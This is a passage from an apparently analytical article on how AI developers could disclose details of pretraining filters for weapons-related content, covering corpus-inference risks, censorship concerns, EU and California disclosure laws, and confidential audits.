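Biderman also objects to the claim, which she describes as a favourite of OpenAI's, that its data is too vast for anyone to know what is in it. Size is a poor reason not to report what a filter did, because the filter has to process every document anyway. Filtering 10 trillion tokens would also take relatively little compute, about 52,000 chip-hours at the rate of the *Deep Ignorance* run, or 2.5% of what OpenAI used to train the larger gpt-oss model.

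### Which details would be cheap to share

This table gives a rough assessment of how strongly each reason supports withholding each item:

| Item | Hazard | Evasion | Competition | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed documents | Strong | Some | Some | Strong |
| Blocklist and classifier files | Strong | Strong | Little | Little |
| Labelled examples | Strong | Some | Little | Some |
| List of sources | Little | Little | Strong | Strong |
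| Replacement data | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| Detailed target definition | Some | Some | Little | Little |
| Model size and training tokens | Little | Little | Some | Little |
| Threshold | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Discarded fraction | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Error rates on a public test set | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Comparison with an unfiltered twin | Little | Little | Little | Little |

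Developers could publish less sensitive versions of some items in the upper rows. WMDP-Bio's questions already fall into six public topics, including dual-use virology and research on viral vectors. A developer could say which of the six its filter targets without creating a new hazard, though a detailed list of hazardous topics might give someone ideas. Model size is commercially sensitive for a flagship product, but much less so for a model trained only for an experiment, such as Anthropic's "medium" one.

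Error rates would be especially useful if several developers measured them on the same documents. Each developer could run its filter, at the threshold it actually used, on the WMDP collections of sensitive and general biology papers, and publish the share of each collection that the filter removed. This would allow the first direct comparison between commercial filters without requiring developers to release them, though it would not show how the filters perform on web pages.

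Developers would disclose little sensitive detail by publishing a comparison between a filtered model and an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. But a company that has never paid to train the unfiltered model has no comparison to publish. It could train a smaller pair for this purpose, as Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues did.

Anthropic may already have more results of this kind. An employee who works on preventing misuse has written publicly that the company considered filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of its training data and decided against it. Removing only very specific information had relatively small effects, and broader filtering had mixed results. Making a model truly unhelpful to a weapons maker would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the model became much less useful to scientists.

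This warning is important and comes from someone in a position to know, but it included no numbers. A researcher who had worked on *Deep Ignorance* asked how much neighbouring knowledge the filtered models lost, whether Anthropic used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, and whether it replaced the removed text. Anthropic could answer all three questions without identifying any documents.

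### What a discarded fraction can reveal

Under some conditions, a discarded fraction does tell rivals something about a corpus. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier at 0.5 removed 0.94% of documents from the web corpus and 2.02% from the annealing mix. Suppose another developer ran the same filter on a combination of those two kinds of text and reported that it removed 1.7%. A rival could then estimate the share of documents that came from the annealing mix:

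(1.7 − 0.94) ÷ (2.02 − 0.94) = 70%

This works only because the rival knows how the filter behaves on each kind of text. Without that knowledge, the rival could not tell whether 1.7% meant a lot of technical biology or a low threshold. A commercial corpus also combines many more than two kinds of text, so many mixtures would produce the same percentage. Some filters also barely distinguish between sources. The blocklist alone removed nearly the same share of both corpora, so its overall figure would reveal little about the proportions.

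Publishing both the number and the percentage of documents removed reveals the approximate size of the corpus. If a filter removed 3.9 million documents, or 0.94% of the total, the corpus contained about 415 million, close to the true figure of 410 million. A developer that wants to keep this secret can publish only the percentage, or a range for it. Readers would learn far more about the gpt-oss filter from even a range like "between 1% and 2%" than from what OpenAI has published.

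### Whether publication would help censors

Ball and Hackemann raise a different concern about sharing these methods. They argue that alignment techniques can serve any purpose, so work meant to prevent harm also gives governments and companies better tools for censorship and manipulation. They do not want alignment research to stop. They define misuse narrowly, as controlling information in ways that violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users.

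Ball and Hackemann consider pretraining filters the hardest of these tools for a censor to use, because they require access to the whole training process and a great deal of computing power. But filters also change a model most deeply. A keyword filter can remove particular facts or historical events, and a classifier can remove more abstract ideas. As evidence that such filtering already happens, they cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies filter out problematic information and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". They also describe a "mainstream values corpus", which the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, developed as officially safe training text.

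Missing knowledge can be harder for users to notice than a refusal. If a chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, users can see that the topic is restricted, but they may not suspect a restriction if its training data left the massacre out. Ball and Hackemann also present the libertarian view that jailbreaks act as insurance against censorship, much as virtual private networks let people reach blocked websites. A jailbreak can't get around a pretraining filter, because the model never learned the filtered information.

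The risk of censorship is a reason for some caution about publishing better filtering methods. A censor would benefit from Rathi and Radford's token filtering, which removes one subject with little effect on others. But that method is already public, and the Chinese companies were using keyword filters before any of the 2025 and 2026 studies appeared. Publishing the details of a particular CBRN filter would give censors little extra help, because a list of virus names does not help them remove political criticism.

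The argument better supports disclosing what a filter targets. If a company says only that it removed "harmful content", outsiders cannot tell whether it removed weapons instructions, political opinions or both. A published definition of the target would give them a specific claim to test.

Ball and Hackemann call for developers to release their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They acknowledge that this would not help if the developer were beyond the reach of the law or the government were the censor. For those cases they recommend standard tests of what a model suppresses, which outsiders could run without the developer's help.

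### What the law requires

Neither the European Union's public summary nor California's AB 2013 requires a developer to disclose a classifier, a threshold or a discarded fraction.

| Subject | EU public summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets, the most important scraped domains, and general descriptions of other data | A high-level summary that includes the sources or owners of datasets |
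| Size | One of three broad ranges for text | The number of data points, in general ranges |
| Filtering | A general description of measures against illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why |
| Classifier, threshold and discarded fraction | Not required | Not required |

The EU duty took effect on August 2, 2025. Models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duty began, so it does not get this extension, and open-source models are not exempt. But even a complete summary would reveal little about its filter. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the size of the data after processing but not before, so readers could not compare the corpus before and after filtering. The template's middle size range for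 text, 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, would also be too wide for that comparison.

The template's section on removing content covers only material illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Explicit instructions for an attack might qualify, but most published virology would not. Developers can describe their measures in general terms and leave out trade secrets. The European Commission says it deliberately protected the precise way companies curate their data. According to Mondaq, a website that carries legal commentary, an earlier draft covered "unwanted content" and would have had developers describe what they considered unwanted. That wording would probably have applied to a CBRN filter.

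Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five public summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major developer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, four days before the EU's AI Office could begin enforcing the rule. The AI Office can now demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it can enforce only what the template requires.

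California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) requires developers to state "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification" and the intended purpose of that work. A developer with a CBRN filter could apparently comply by saying it filtered the data for safety. Earlier versions of the bill, quoted in analyses by the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, called for "a description of any cleaning", which might have required a developer to explain how its filter worked.

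OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes its systems together rather than individually and again gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens". The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so brief summaries may become the norm. The courts could still strike down the law. Popular AI reports that a federal appeals court heard xAI's challenge on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled ten days later. Developers must still publish summaries in the meantime.

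### Checking without publication

A developer could let a government institute or an independent auditor examine its filter in confidence and publish only the results. Ball and Hackemann note that the EU's AI Act already requires developers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities, separately from the public summary. An audit of a CBRN filter might work like this:

1. The auditor reruns the filter on a random part of the original corpus and compares the share removed with the developer's figure.
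2. Experts label a random sample of the removed documents to measure precision. With 1,000 documents, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points at most.
3. The auditor adds known hazardous documents to the corpus and counts how many the filter removes, to measure recall. If it catches 95% of 500 documents, the margin of error is about 2 points.
4. The auditor checks the training records to confirm that the developer trained the model on the filtered corpus.

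Adding known documents is more practical than searching for the ones the filter missed. The hypothetical filter in the first section left 500 hazardous documents among 941,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about five of them. However, the result applies only to the kinds of document the auditor adds, so these should include web pages, lectures and forum posts as well as scientific papers.

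METR's review of gpt-oss shows that a company will share unpublished material with outsiders under a confidentiality agreement, but it did not cover the pretraining filter. *Deep Ignorance* is a closer example, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in research on a filter whose removed documents the public cannot see. But the institute helped run the experiment rather than independently checking a company's claim.

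The public would still have to trust the auditor, and a developer with the right to approve the audit report could hold back an embarrassing result. The developer and auditor could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance which figures the auditor will publish, whatever they turn out to be.
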